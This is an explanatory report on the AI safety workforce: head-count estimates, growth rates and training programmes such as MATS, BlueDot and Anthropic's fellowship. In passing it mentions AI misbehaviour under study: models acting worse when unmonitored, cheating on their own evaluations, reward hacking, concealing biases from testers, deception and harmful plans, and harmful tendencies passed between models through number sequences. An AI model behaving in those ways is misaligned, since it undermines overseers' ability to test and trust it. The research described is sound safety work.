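# Training people to work on AI safety: how many are needed, how they learn, and who trains them

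## What the AI safety workforce is and how people enter it

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, whether caused by people who misuse them or by systems that act against their makers' intentions. In 2017 a few dozen people did this work full time, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people to take up such careers. By 2025 more than a thousand did. They work in AI companies, universities, charities and government departments, and many entered the field through courses and short training programmes that hardly existed before 2021.

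The field has two main branches. Technical safety research looks for ways to understand, test and secure AI systems and to align them with what people intend. AI governance is research, policy and advocacy on the laws, standards and institutions that steer AI. Capabilities work, which is research and engineering meant to make AI systems more powerful or useful, is separate and employs far more people. Counts of the field usually use full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person working full time or several part-timers who add up to one. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that there are about 600 FTEs in technical work and 500 in the rest of the field.

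### What they do all day

Suppose a technical researcher wants to know whether a language model behaves worse when nothing suggests that it is being monitored. She might spend a month reading and discussing with colleagues which version of the question is worth testing. She might then spend one to six months writing code, running experiments overnight, and using the results to decide what to try next. If something works, she needs another month to do the final runs and write the paper. Much of the work is debugging. A minority of researchers write almost no code and work on mathematics instead.

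Governance research involves more talking. In the forum thread *What's the best way to get a sense of the day-to-day*, two researchers gave rough estimates of how they spend their time. One spent 30% of a project stage on conversations and preparing for them, 10% on finding things to read, and none on technical papers. The other, whose work is closer to practice, estimated 30% for reading draft or upcoming rules and 50% for finding problems in them, either by talking to the people affected or from personal experience.

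Some AI safety workers are civil servants, such as those on the cyber and autonomy team at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute's *Expression of Interest*, a standing job advertisement, lists the team's work as building simulated computer networks for models to attack, testing new models before release, and checking odd behaviour such as a model cheating in its own evaluation. Most salary offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. Senior staff do more policy-like work. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, previously led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. He explains in *Why I joined AISI* that he spends most of his time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe under stated conditions, and also advises on evaluations and diplomacy.

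A generalist runs operations, programmes or organisations rather than doing research. Rachel Weinberg, whose story is one of several collected in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (Bergal, 2026), took a semester off university to study AI safety and decided that research was not for her. She worked as a web developer and later founded The Curve, a conference for people from opposing camps on AI. Running such an event involves managing invitation lists and suppliers, and an earlier conference where Weinberg helped out had to change venue at the last minute. Much generalist work is field-building, which means recruiting, training, funding and connecting people so that a field grows.

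### One newcomer's route

Field-builders use the term "talent pipeline" for the steps from first hearing of a subject to holding a job in it, together with the programmes that serve each step. Hanna, a hypothetical second-year mathematics student, follows a route that borrows from the careers in Bergal's essay. Bergal admits she picked the stories partly for effect. She works for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder of AI safety work, which pays for many of the programmes on Hanna's route.

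Many people first hear of AI safety when a friend takes them to a student reading group. In 2023 Bergal's team asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four biggest influences on their careers. A quarter named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours and 12% named an effective altruism conference. Members of the effective altruism movement try to work out how to do the most good, and many of the field's early recruits came from it. The shares are probably too high, as Bergal acknowledges, because her team found some respondents through field-building organisations and all of them knew that a funder of such groups was asking. Whether people get past this stage depends mostly on luck. Their university may have no group, because groups easily collapse without strong organisers, or they may watch an alarming video that gives them no idea where to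 go next.

Then she applies to an introductory course, which involves a couple of hours of reading a week and a discussion in a small group. She may not get a place, or she may drop out when exams come. She may also finish the course convinced that the problem matters but have nobody to talk to about it. Adam Kaufman, now at the research organisation Redwood Research, told Bergal that he probably wouldn't have seriously considered a career in AI safety without being around clever people who were planning one.

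Places on supervised projects are scarce. Hanna applies for a fellowship, a selective and usually paid programme in which newcomers spend weeks or months on a project under a mentor, who is an experienced researcher or policy specialist. 80,000 Hours reports that one round of a three-month policy fellowship at the research institute IAPS drew thousands of applications. A mentor can take only a few people, and some rejected applicants do not try again. Lack of money stops others. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, began with a personal grant, which he recalls settled his worries about whether the move was financially responsible. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Field Building* programme offers a smaller sum, $2,000, to students who have found a research mentor.

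Hanna's first job may be harder to get than her fellowship. Some jobs attract hundreds of people, but few applicants have what the employer wants, and those few tend to receive several offers, so an organisation can reject hundreds of people and still fail to hire. Hanna has only one project to show employers, so she might do a second fellowship and then a third, or take a capabilities job at an AI company.

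If Hanna does get in, she could be supervising others within a few years. One obstacle is that she may prefer to do research herself. The Pathfinder Fellowship trains people to build university groups, but most of its participants so far have gone into research instead. Others fear that field-building is not a real career and that they could not return to research afterwards. The field has many beginners and few experienced managers, and when researchers decline to mentor, there are fewer places for newcomers like Hanna.

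Real careers are messier. Someone handed Hobbhahn a book about superintelligent AI in his first week of university in 2015, and he started safety research seven years later. Max Nadeau, now a grantmaker, went to California expecting to stay three days and stayed six weeks, teaching on a programming course that turned into an internship. Experienced people may skip the early steps. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* says they know two doctors with public health backgrounds who now work on AI risk.

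These stories don't show how much credit a programme deserves, since Hanna might have entered the field without the course. A programme's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. 80,000 Hours gives the example of BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses. BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, of whom nearly 1,000 now have full-time AI safety jobs. If the courses made each of those people about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption, though, and 1,000 is surprisingly high for a field of roughly that size. Either most of the field has passed through BlueDot, or the field has grown a great deal since 2025, or the two counts are based on different definitions of an AI safety job.

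### How the field grew

In 2014 the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley did almost all the work on AI safety. They spent $1.75 million between them that year, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), which counts only groups explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, also published in 2014, brought the subject to a wider public.

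Large funding arrived in 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a Boston charity. The institute chose 37 research teams to share about $7 million, some of it from Open Philanthropy (Future of Life Institute, 2015). More than 300 groups had applied. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that all earlier investment had gone into making systems more intelligent and that this was the first to go into the wisdom to manage them (Carrier Management, 2015). That was somewhat exaggerated, since MIRI and Oxford were already spending money on such work.

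By 2016 spending had reached about $6.6 million and more than 50 organisations had a programme on the subject, but very few people worked on it. MIRI, the largest research group, had seven research fellows, and Google DeepMind had three or four FTEs, most of them new. A commenter in the forum thread *How much funding and researchers were in AI and AI safety in 2018?* counted 37 researchers with a safety focus in September 2018, plus those at MIRI, and another 38 who spent part of their time on it. This roughly matches the "few dozen" given by 80,000 Hours. AI Impacts noted that funding for strategy and policy work lagged, probably because nobody had worked out how to train people for it, and suggested a master's or doctoral course at an existing university.

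Acelas (2025), in *How did the AI Safety talent pipeline come to work so well?*, divides the history into periods of ideas (before 2016), skills (2016 to 2021) and conversion (from 2022). By the conversion period, the community had the arguments and experience to absorb a rush of newcomers. He calls this account naive and asks readers what it leaves out, but it fits what happened in 2021. Organisers in Cambridge, England, had a reading group that newcomers tried once and abandoned because they could not follow it, while the regulars tired of explaining the basics. The organisers replaced it with a structured seven-week course. They expected around 50 applications for the summer round and received more than 250. Late that year, students at Stanford started MATS, a fellowship in alignment research, with one mentor. Open Philanthropy recommended $195,000 in grants for it. By October 2022 the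 programme had 17 mentors, according to the announcement *SERI MATS Program Winter 2022 Cohort*.

ChatGPT came out the following month. The field grew from about 400 FTEs in 2022 to nearly three times as many in 2025. 80,000 Hours credits both the courses and fellowships and the sudden popularity of tools like ChatGPT, but nobody can say how much of the growth would have happened without the courses and fellowships. Kairos and Constellation, which both run training programmes, estimate that about 2,000 people will go through AI safety research fellowships in 2026, nearly twice the number of FTEs in the entire field a year earlier. They expect about 300 more to go through fellowships of other kinds.

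### Benefits and risks in one head

Few people who recruit for AI safety present AI as simply bad. The Center for AI Safety says in *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI* that AI could profoundly benefit the world if people develop and use it safely, and 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research career review* describes both huge benefits and risks that could be existential. One reason is that the same ability often brings both benefits and risks. A model that finds flaws in software can help the owner repair them and help an attacker exploit them. For each system and use, people who test such models have to weigh what attackers would gain from a release against what defenders would lose if the developer held the model back.

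Governments also want people who will never do safety research to understand AI's risks. US Congress' *Public Law 117–207* (2022) ordered yearly AI training for the officials who buy technology for federal agencies, so that they would know the "capabilities and risks associated with AI". Buyers who don't know both may pay for a system that discriminates or turn down a useful tool. The topics, which the legal database ETO AGORA reproduces, include how AI works, how it can benefit the government, what risks it poses and how to reduce them. The risks that Congress named are discrimination and loss of privacy, which are much less severe than the risks most people in AI safety worry about.

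The EU's AI Act has a broader scope. Its definition of AI literacy, quoted in REFRAIME's *Glossary*, covers the skills to use AI in an informed way and an awareness of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. Companies that provide or use AI systems must help their staff acquire this literacy, but since July 2026 they no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a given level, as AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains. Such a duty gives a little knowledge to a vast number of employees. It will not produce people who can test a frontier model, which is why the UK built its institute inside a government department, with its own technical staff.

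The specialists' own work also carries both benefits and risks. Irving writes that technical safety work at AI companies both improves safety and speeds up AI progress as a whole. He thinks the arguments for doing it anyway are often correct, but he felt uneasy living with them day to day, which was one of his reasons for moving to government.

### What people disagree about

People disagree about whether recruiting helps at all. Some commenters on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* argue that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic grew, loosely speaking, out of earlier efforts to interest people in AI risk, so field-building may have done more to hasten the danger than to reduce it. Defenders answer that without those efforts the world would face the same risks with less understanding and less time to prepare.

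Those who do want to recruit disagree about how many people are needed. 80,000 Hours wants more people in nearly every role, because the AI industry is growing faster than the safety field. One LessWrong commenter expects that perhaps half of those who start in the next year will always be worse at research than AI systems, and would already put less effort into attracting beginners. Another replies that very little of the good these newcomers do comes from their research.

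The kind of person matters as much as the number. Bergal thinks many of the people the larger safety organisations are now hiring would do more good founding or helping to lead training organisations. This view suits her employer's programme, but several researchers outside it agree. People also disagree about where the training should happen. Fellowships developed outside universities, run by charities and paid for by a handful of donors. The alternatives are degree courses, posts inside government, and safety teaching for everyone who builds AI, the great majority of whom will never call themselves safety researchers.

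## How many people work on AI safety

The usual estimate of the field's size is about 600 technical full-time equivalents (FTEs) and 500 non-technical ones, who work on governance research, policy and advocacy. Both figures come from the spreadsheets of one person, Stephen McAleese, who published them in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* in September 2025. His first estimate, three years earlier, was 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs.

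### How McAleese counted

McAleese listed every organisation he could find, using web searches, an AI research tool and data from Ryan Kidd of MATS. As a training programme, MATS has some interest in the field looking small. For each organisation, he checked the team page, LinkedIn and what its people had published, then made what he calls an "intuitive guess" at the number of FTEs. He added up the guesses for each year from 2010 to 2025 and fitted a curve to the totals.

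The technical list comes to 604 FTEs at organisations that were still active. Six entries account for about a third of the total: the UK's AI Security Institute (50), Anthropic (40), the model-testing group METR (31), Google DeepMind (30), Apart Research (30) and Goodfire (29), a company that studies what happens inside models. More than half of the active entries have five people or fewer, and a few have only one researcher. The total also includes 48 FTEs at MATS, Constellation and the London Initiative for AI Safety, which exist largely to train and house researchers.

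The non-technical list is more mixed. Its largest entries are the European AI Office (50 FTEs) and the Centre for Governance of AI (40), but it also includes Pause AI (20), which campaigns for a halt to AI development, and the funder Open Philanthropy (15).

### Mistakes and gaps

The published tables contain some small errors. The rows of the technical table add up to 629 FTEs, or 604 without three groups that McAleese marks as closed, but the printed total is 645. That total seems to come from an earlier version that listed Apart Research twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. McAleese deleted the duplicate after a reader spotted it. On the non-technical side, the text gives 49 organisations and 500 FTEs, while the table has 45 organisations and 489 FTEs. These errors matter little because the differences are under 3% and the guesses behind the figures are far less precise.

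The individual entries are a bigger problem. The list gives 10 FTEs to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, but a researcher there put the true figure at about 18, not counting colleagues who work on other things. Another reader thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, rather than the 30 listed. Other entries are too high. The non-technical list gives 25 FTEs to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but a member of the centre guessed that only a quarter of its work bears on the risks of very advanced AI, which would leave about six FTEs.

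The company figures look especially low. McAleese gives OpenAI 15 technical FTEs and Anthropic 40. He explained that he had looked at each company's research agenda and publications and counted only teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability. This leaves out engineers who spend part of their week on safety and anyone whose work the company does not publish. Outsiders can't easily get better figures. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on their safety practices, relies mainly on public information, and the institute has no way to verify what companies report. Only five of the nine answered its survey.

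McAleese also missed whole groups of people. The CHAI researcher pointed out that many academics work on safety without using the label or belonging to a safety organisation, and that the count left out several Chinese institutes, including some that do use the label. He suggested describing the result as the number of people at AI safety organisations, and McAleese agreed that this was what he had measured.

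One reader used McAleese's revisions to estimate how many people his count misses. In 2022 McAleese put the technical field of 2016 at fewer than 50 people, but in 2025 he put it at more than 100. The reader reasoned that if McAleese keeps finding people who have been working for years, he is presumably missing a similar share today, and calculated that the true number might be 50–100% higher than his current count. That would put the technical field at roughly 900 to 1,200 FTEs.

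This argument is only partly right, because McAleese had also changed his method. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation began with one FTE and grew steadily to its present size. In 2025 he used each organisation's present size for every year since it was founded, so he counted 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, the year it opened. The new method would have raised the figures for past years even if he had found nobody new. He accepts that his figure of about 50 for 2015 is too high. A reader who was around at the time remembers 30 at most.

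### Other counts

80,000 Hours estimated in December 2022 that 400 people were working directly on existential risk from AI, with a 90% chance that the true number was between 200 and 1,000. About three quarters of the 400 were in technical research. 80,000 Hours reached this figure by taking the geometric mean of three estimates (the cube root of their product). For technical work, the estimates were 196, 267 and 580. The lowest came from a database of organisations. The highest came from a method that also counted a share of academic computer science, and it had a range of 125 to 1,848. The middle one was McAleese's 2022 count, slightly adjusted, so the agreement between 80,000 Hours and McAleese for that year is weaker evidence than it looks.

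80,000 Hours also estimated that about 800 people work in supporting roles, such as operations, but its range was 2 to 2,357, so the estimate is very uncertain. Its more recent figure for the whole field is "a few thousand". This may be higher than McAleese's 1,100 because it includes supporting staff and part-time academics, or because McAleese missed half the field. 80,000 Hours has no obvious motive to exaggerate the number, since it advises people to enter AI safety partly because few others have.

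Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) gives a rough estimate of how many people at AI companies focus on making AI safe. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI have about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. Roughly 200 of them work at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. These figures are weak evidence because they are second-hand and Olson's method is unclear.

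Even so, Olson's figures are hard to reconcile with McAleese's. His two lists have 105 FTEs at those four companies, 85 technical and 20 non-technical. Olson has 373, including about 200 at OpenAI, where he has 25. Six months of hiring could explain some of the difference, but most of it probably comes from the definition, since McAleese set out to count research teams and Olson everyone in a safety role. Replacing his 105 with her 373 would raise the total for the whole field to nearly 1,400.

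Nobody seems to have repeated the full count in 2026. The closest thing is a LinkedIn figure from October, reported in InternetUA's Ukrainian news story *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026). It shows that vacancies related to AI safety rose by 91% in twelve months. But it measures vacancies rather than people working in the field, and LinkedIn's category is very broad. McAleese would probably not count two of the jobs in the story, a policy strategist for child and family safety at Google and an analyst at Anthropic who enforces usage rules, partly to protect children.

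### Who counts

AI safety is not the only field with this problem. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that measures of the AI workforce in general often lump together roles that need quite different skills. In safety, the boundary also depends on which harms people consider serious. Three hypothetical people show how much the choice of boundary can change a count, even one limited to work on serious harm from advanced AI.

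Whether an engineer who maintains a chatbot's filter works on AI safety depends on which requests the filter blocks. If it exists to keep people from getting help with biological weapons, she is preventing serious harm and belongs in the total, but she is one of the 600 technical researchers only if she also studies how such filters fail. If it mostly catches swearing and pirated song lyrics, she works outside the field. Filters often do both jobs, so a fair count would include only the share of her time spent on the serious cases, which team pages don't show. Companies employ many people like her, and a count that includes them all will be closer to Olson's figure than to McAleese's.

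A fairness researcher, such as one who tests whether a model rates job applicants differently by race, is harder to classify. The Future of Life Institute uses "safety" in both a wide and a narrow sense. Its index draws on a safety benchmark that scores models partly on fairness, but when the institute grades companies' technical safety research, it looks for work relevant to extreme risks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) treats safety and fairness as separate dimensions of responsible AI and warns that improving one dimension can worsen another.

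It is better to leave him out of the count. Discrimination can do serious harm, but a crude scoring formula can discriminate as much as an advanced model, and most fairness research would be needed even without advanced AI. He would count if he studied, for example, how a powerful model conceals its biases from the people testing it. McAleese is inconsistent on this. He includes no group devoted to fairness in his technical list, but in his non-technical list he gives 15 FTEs each to the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which both work on a wide range of social harms. If only a quarter of the work at those two and the Leverhulme Centre counted, his estimate of 500 would fall by about 40.

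The last case is a professor of computer science who publishes one paper on stopping users from tricking a model into ignoring its rules, and spends the rest of the year on something else. A headcount includes her as one safety researcher. Counting in FTEs is more sensible, and might make her a tenth of one. McAleese's method leaves her out unless her laboratory is on his list, in which case it may also count several of her students. There may be thousands of such professors, and they are one reason 80,000 Hours estimated 580 technical FTEs when it included academic work and 196 when it used the database.

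Given these decisions, the field probably had between 1,300 and 1,900 FTEs in late 2025. The lower figure is McAleese's total with Olson's company numbers substituted and the 40 or so FTEs of broader work removed. The upper figure is the same, but with the technical staff outside the companies doubled, in line with the most pessimistic reading of his revisions. Neither figure includes each year's fellows in training programmes, most of whom are not yet in a job.

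### How fast the field is growing

McAleese's exponential curve for technical staff rises by 21% a year, doubling about every 3.6 years. At that rate, the 600 technical FTEs of September 2025 would become about 770 by December 2026, 1,200 in spring 2029 and 2,400 near the end of 2032.

The number of technical organisations grew slightly faster, at 24% a year, so the newer ones tend to be smaller. McAleese found that a straight line fitted the non-technical side well, and he gives a growth rate of about 30% a year. With straight-line growth, the percentage rate falls as the total rises, so the 30% is a poor guide to the future.

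Other ways of using the same data give quite different rates for the technical field:

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Curve fitted to technical FTEs, 2010–2025 | 21% | 3.6 years |
| Technical FTEs from the 2025 list, 2022–2025 (386 to 604) | 16% | 4.6 years |
| Technical FTEs as published in 2022 and 2025 (300 to 600) | 26% | 3.0 years |
| All FTEs as published in 2022 and 2025 (400 to 1,100) | 40% | 2.1 years |

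The 386 in the second row is the sum of the 2025 entries for organisations that existed in 2022. It is almost certainly too high for 2022, because it includes, for example, all 40 of Anthropic's safety researchers in 2025. That makes the 16% growth rate too low. The fitted 21% is too low as well, because both rates include growth from new organisations but not from hiring by existing ones. The rates in the last two rows are too high, because they are based on a short list from 2022 and a longer one from 2025, and some of the apparent growth is just McAleese getting better at finding people. The true growth rate for technical staff since 2022 is probably between 20% and 30%.

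Some outside evidence also suggests that governance research has grown faster than that. In 2022 McAleese found 45 Google Scholar profiles tagged "AI governance", and in 2025 he found more than 300. But researchers choose their own tags, and the phrase became fashionable in those years, so many of the 300 may have been doing similar work under another name before they adopted the tag.

Whether safety is keeping up with the rest of AI depends on which of these rates is right. A reader of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated that the number of people in capabilities work grows by 30–40% a year. If safety research grows by 21%, its size relative to capabilities work shrinks by 7–14% a year. If the whole safety field has grown by 40%, it has kept pace. The reader's estimate is also rough, because it rests on the growth of company headcounts, which include sales and office staff, and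 on the number of machine learning papers, which had roughly doubled every two years. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, and according to Mentat it was reported in March 2026 to be planning to nearly double its staff within the year. It would have to add nearly 200 safety staff to keep them at the same share of the company.

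## How the courses and fellowships work

Most training for AI safety happens in short programmes outside universities, and few charge participants. They range from courses of under a week, which are fairly easy to get into, to paid research fellowships that accept fewer than one applicant in ten.

### Courses, student groups and bootcamps

Many people start with BlueDot Impact. Its course on AGI strategy takes five days, and its technical course takes six. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do most intellectual work as well as a person.) New rounds open often. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists deadlines a week apart in November 2026 for the strategy course and a course on governing the most advanced AI. A BlueDot certificate helps a little with applications to more selective programmes, but research output helps much more.

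Kairos, which runs the Pathfinder Fellowship, reaches many students with a small staff by working through the organisers of student groups. It had only three employees until spring 2026, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026).

ARENA is a bootcamp in London for engineers who want to move into safety research. It lasts four to five weeks and pays for travel, visas, accommodation and meals. Applicants need to know Python and some linear algebra, calculus and probability. Participants learn how language models are built and practise mechanistic interpretability, which means studying a model's internal activity to work out how it produces its answers. ARENA publishes its whole curriculum, so people who don't get a place can work through it alone or in an online study group. Many fellowship mentors assume that applicants already know the material.

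### Part-time projects

SPAR and AI Safety Camp let people try research without leaving a job or a degree. Participants work remotely and unpaid, usually in a small team under a mentor, and they apply to particular projects rather than to the programme as a whole. One project on SPAR's spring 2026 list aimed to detect signs of deception inside a model and stop a harmful plan before the model carried it out. Another compared controls on explosives and drug ingredients with the screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, to judge whether the screening is likely to work.

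Part-time programmes are much easier to enter than full-time ones. Someone who applied to three to five SPAR projects in autumn 2025 had about a 20% chance of getting into one. AI Safety Camp took applications for its teams in the second half of November 2026. Participants usually aim for a first research result, ideally a conference paper, and often need more than one project to get it.

### Full-time fellowships

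Full-time fellowships are closer to temporary research jobs. Pivotal's lasts nine weeks and takes place in London. Its fellows have ranged from an 18-year-old undergraduate to a software engineer with 20 years of experience, according to *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*, Pivotal's advertisement for its seventh round. *Astra Fellowship 2027* (Isaac O, 2026) describes a five-month fellowship, held in person at Constellation's offices in Berkeley, for people who are moving into AI safety full time. Astra does not require earlier safety experience and also takes people who want to found organisations. Zurek came through its field-building track and doubts that she could have entered field-building without it.

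AI companies also run programmes. Anthropic's fellows spend four months running experiments under the company's researchers and are paid $3,850 a week, according to *Anthropic Opens AI Safety Fellows Program With $15K Monthly Compute* (Almeida, 2026). In one project that Anthropic describes, fellows had a model that preferred owls write out sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on those numbers. The second model came to prefer owls too. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way, even after the data was carefully filtered, but only when both models were built from the same base model.

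The fellowships pay very different amounts:

| Programme | Length | Total pay | Pay per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASR Labs, London | 13 weeks | £15,000 | £5,000 |
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $19,200 | $6,400 |
| Astra | 5 months | $42,000 | $8,400 |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | about $67,000 | about $16,700 |

MATS adds free housing and meals, which are worth a lot in Berkeley, but Anthropic still pays far more. MATS also runs a residency for researchers with their own long-term plans. The residency pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year for 6 to 24 months and has at most 30 places a year.

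### How MATS chooses its fellows

MATS is the largest full-time programme, with about 120 fellows and 100 mentors in each round, and has published the most about how it selects people. Its mentors work alone or together in "streams", each with its own research agenda. Until 2025, applicants filled in a short form for MATS and then applied separately to each stream they wanted to join, and each stream reviewed its own applications. MATS centralised part of the review in the following round and all of the early stages for summer 2026.

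The new process had three stages. First, applicants described their background and chose research tracks, and a language model screened out those who clearly fell short. Next, a language model scored the remaining applications against set criteria. Finally, applicants applied to particular streams, whose mentors interviewed or tested some of them and ranked the ones they wanted.

On the empirical track, which covers experiments on models and attracted most of the applicants, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. The technical score was 50% machine learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. Applicants whose past research was in a field adjacent to the streams' work kept 85% of their research marks, and those from a distant field kept 60%. A physicist with full marks in everything, but whose research had nothing to do with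 AI safety, would therefore have scored 80 out of 100.

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the results, apart from the last row, which comes from MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*:

| Stage, summer 2026 | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got as far as a test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
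| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |
| Accepted | 108 | 4.9% |

The matching analysis counts 1,059 people at the mentor stage instead of 804, so the middle rows are less certain than the top and bottom ones.

About 70% of the applicants whom no stream ranked were eliminated based on a language model's grading, before any mentor looked at them. This is unusual, as Zurek reports that people who run these programmes are generally very sceptical of letting AI review CVs, except perhaps to reject the most obvious mismatches.

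Of the 108 people who accepted, 37% got their first choice of mentor and 61% got one of their top three. Another 17% joined a stream that wasn't on their list, in many cases because they hadn't submitted a list.

### Does the selection work?

MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of five rounds of applications, compared the scores of applicants whom a stream ranked with the scores of those whom no stream ranked. Among applicants who reached the mentors, a randomly chosen ranked applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one 68% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The figure for all applicants is 82%, but that includes people with low scores, most of whom never reached the mentors and so could not be ranked.

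Predicting who will do well once admitted is much harder. The whole application explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the round. In three rounds, scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but were unrelated to how mentors rated them afterwards. This may be partly because people who did badly on the test were rarely admitted, so nobody knows how they would have done. The mentors' ratings are also crude, since a mentor who likes a fellow tends to give high marks for everything.

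The analysis did not yet have ratings from summer 2026, so it can't show whether full central review picks better people. The previous round, which was partly centralised, brought no visible improvement. The clearest benefit is probably the time saved, because applicants no longer write to every stream at the start and mentors read far fewer weak applications.

The analysis recommended giving the coding test little or no weight. MATS still gives empirical applicants a three-to-five-hour coding assessment for the round starting in January 2027, though it may be a different one. Applicants first write two long answers and take a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who advance apply to streams and complete any interviews and tests the mentors set. The final matching uses rankings from both applicants and mentors.

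MATS says it welcomes people whom traditional routes overlook, including technical researchers with no background in machine learning. But according to the notes for The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview with MATS co-director Ryan Kidd, applicants in practice need some tangible research output. A good physicist may have that, but a newcomer straight from a BlueDot course usually won't, which is why the part-time projects matter. People who had applied before did better than first-time applicants, although MATS can't tell whether they had improved or were just more determined.

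### Twelve weeks with a mentor

The summer 2026 round of MATS ran for 12 weeks from June to August, in Berkeley, in London or remotely, depending on the mentor. MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget, along with housing, meals and travel. For winter 2027, it raised the stipend to $19,200 and the computing budget to as much as $24,000 on non-technical streams and $48,000 on technical ones, according to its announcement.

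According to an older version of MATS's *Program Overview*, fellows spend only one to two hours a week with their mentors, plus messages in between. How projects are chosen depends on the stream. Anthropic's mentors at MATS pitch a range of projects, let fellows pitch their own, and then match fellows to projects and mentors. In OpenAI's stream, most fellows work with one or two mentors on a project that fits the mentors' current research.

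Research managers, the MATS staff who meet most fellows and mentors every week, fill some of the gap. Their main job is to keep projects moving. If a fellow has spent two weeks on an experiment that isn't working, the research manager may help her decide whether to fix it or drop it, and make sure her mentor hears about the problem. Research managers also coach fellows on productivity, give career advice and help with conference submissions and job applications. In theory, the role is easier to fill than a mentor's because a research manager doesn't have to be an outstanding researcher.

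Fellows have two milestones. The first has usually been a research plan, which in an older version of the programme had to explain what danger the project addressed and how the work would reduce it. The second is a poster at a closing symposium. Fellows can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. According to a guide for applicants (MATS, 2026), the decision depends on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the two milestones. About 75% of fellows stay on after the first 12 weeks, so most spend close to a year in the programme.

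### Thousands of fellows and some empty places

Kairos and Constellation's estimate for 2026, about 2,000 research fellows and 300 others, is close to Zurek's. She expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships that year, and her best guess is that governance and policy programmes will add hundreds more. She doesn't explain where her figure for research fellowships comes from, so the two estimates may not be independent.

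Neither estimate means that the field will gain 2,000 workers. Even if every research fellow worked full time for 12 weeks, together they would do only as much work as about 460 full-time employees do in a year, and many fellows are part-time. Someone like Hanna, who does one fellowship after another, may also be counted more than once.

Zurek's unpublished research puts acceptance rates below 3% at many research fellowships. MATS made offers to 5.7% of its summer applicants. A roadmap that Larkin cites gives 3–10% for selective full-time programmes, except for Anthropic's, which accepted about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applications. That would be about 30 people.

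These rates make the field look harder to enter than it is, because people apply to several programmes at once. Suppose five fellowships have 40 places each and the same 1,000 people apply to all of them. Each fellowship can accept only 4% of its applicants, but together they can accept 20%.

Yet many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for, according to Zurek. One possible reason is that they make offers to the same people. In the same example, the five fellowships' 200 offers might go to only 100 applicants. Each person can accept only one, so 100 places would stay empty unless the programmes made offers to people lower on their lists. To avoid this, MATS keeps a waiting list, which had 63 people on it in summer 2026, when 18 offers went unaccepted.

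A place also usually belongs to a particular mentor. If a mentor who works on computer chip security finds nobody suitable, her place can't simply go to a good applicant who wants to study deception. At MATS, no stream ranked about three quarters of the people who reached the mentors. Mentors have reason to be cautious, since a fellow who needs constant help takes time they would otherwise spend on research. In governance, Zurek suspects that programmes leave places empty because too few applicants meet the basic requirements.

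How much of this is a mistake depends on how good the rejected applicants are, and the MATS data suggest that nobody can judge that very precisely from an application. Some of them would surely have done as well as those who got in, but lowering the bar everywhere would be an expensive way to find them. Zurek suggests cheaper options, such as telling near-misses that they were close, or letting them skip to the interview stage at a similar programme. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* proposes a grid of fellowships, sorted by subject and expected experience, that programmes could use to point people elsewhere. Its author admits that the placements are partly guesswork.

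### What the projects are about

Pranjal Garg read many project descriptions while spending several months applying for AI safety research jobs, mostly without success. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026) collects the public project lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp and labels each project by theme. Garg regards a fellowship project as a senior researcher's bet on what is worth training people to do.

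SPAR and Pivotal both offer projects on mechanistic interpretability, which is one of those themes, and on AI control, which covers methods for preventing a model from doing harm even if it tries to. At MATS, Anthropic's stream covers control, supervising models on tasks that people find hard to check, and the welfare of models. OpenAI's stream adds resistance to attacks and "reward hacking", where a model scores well without doing the task.

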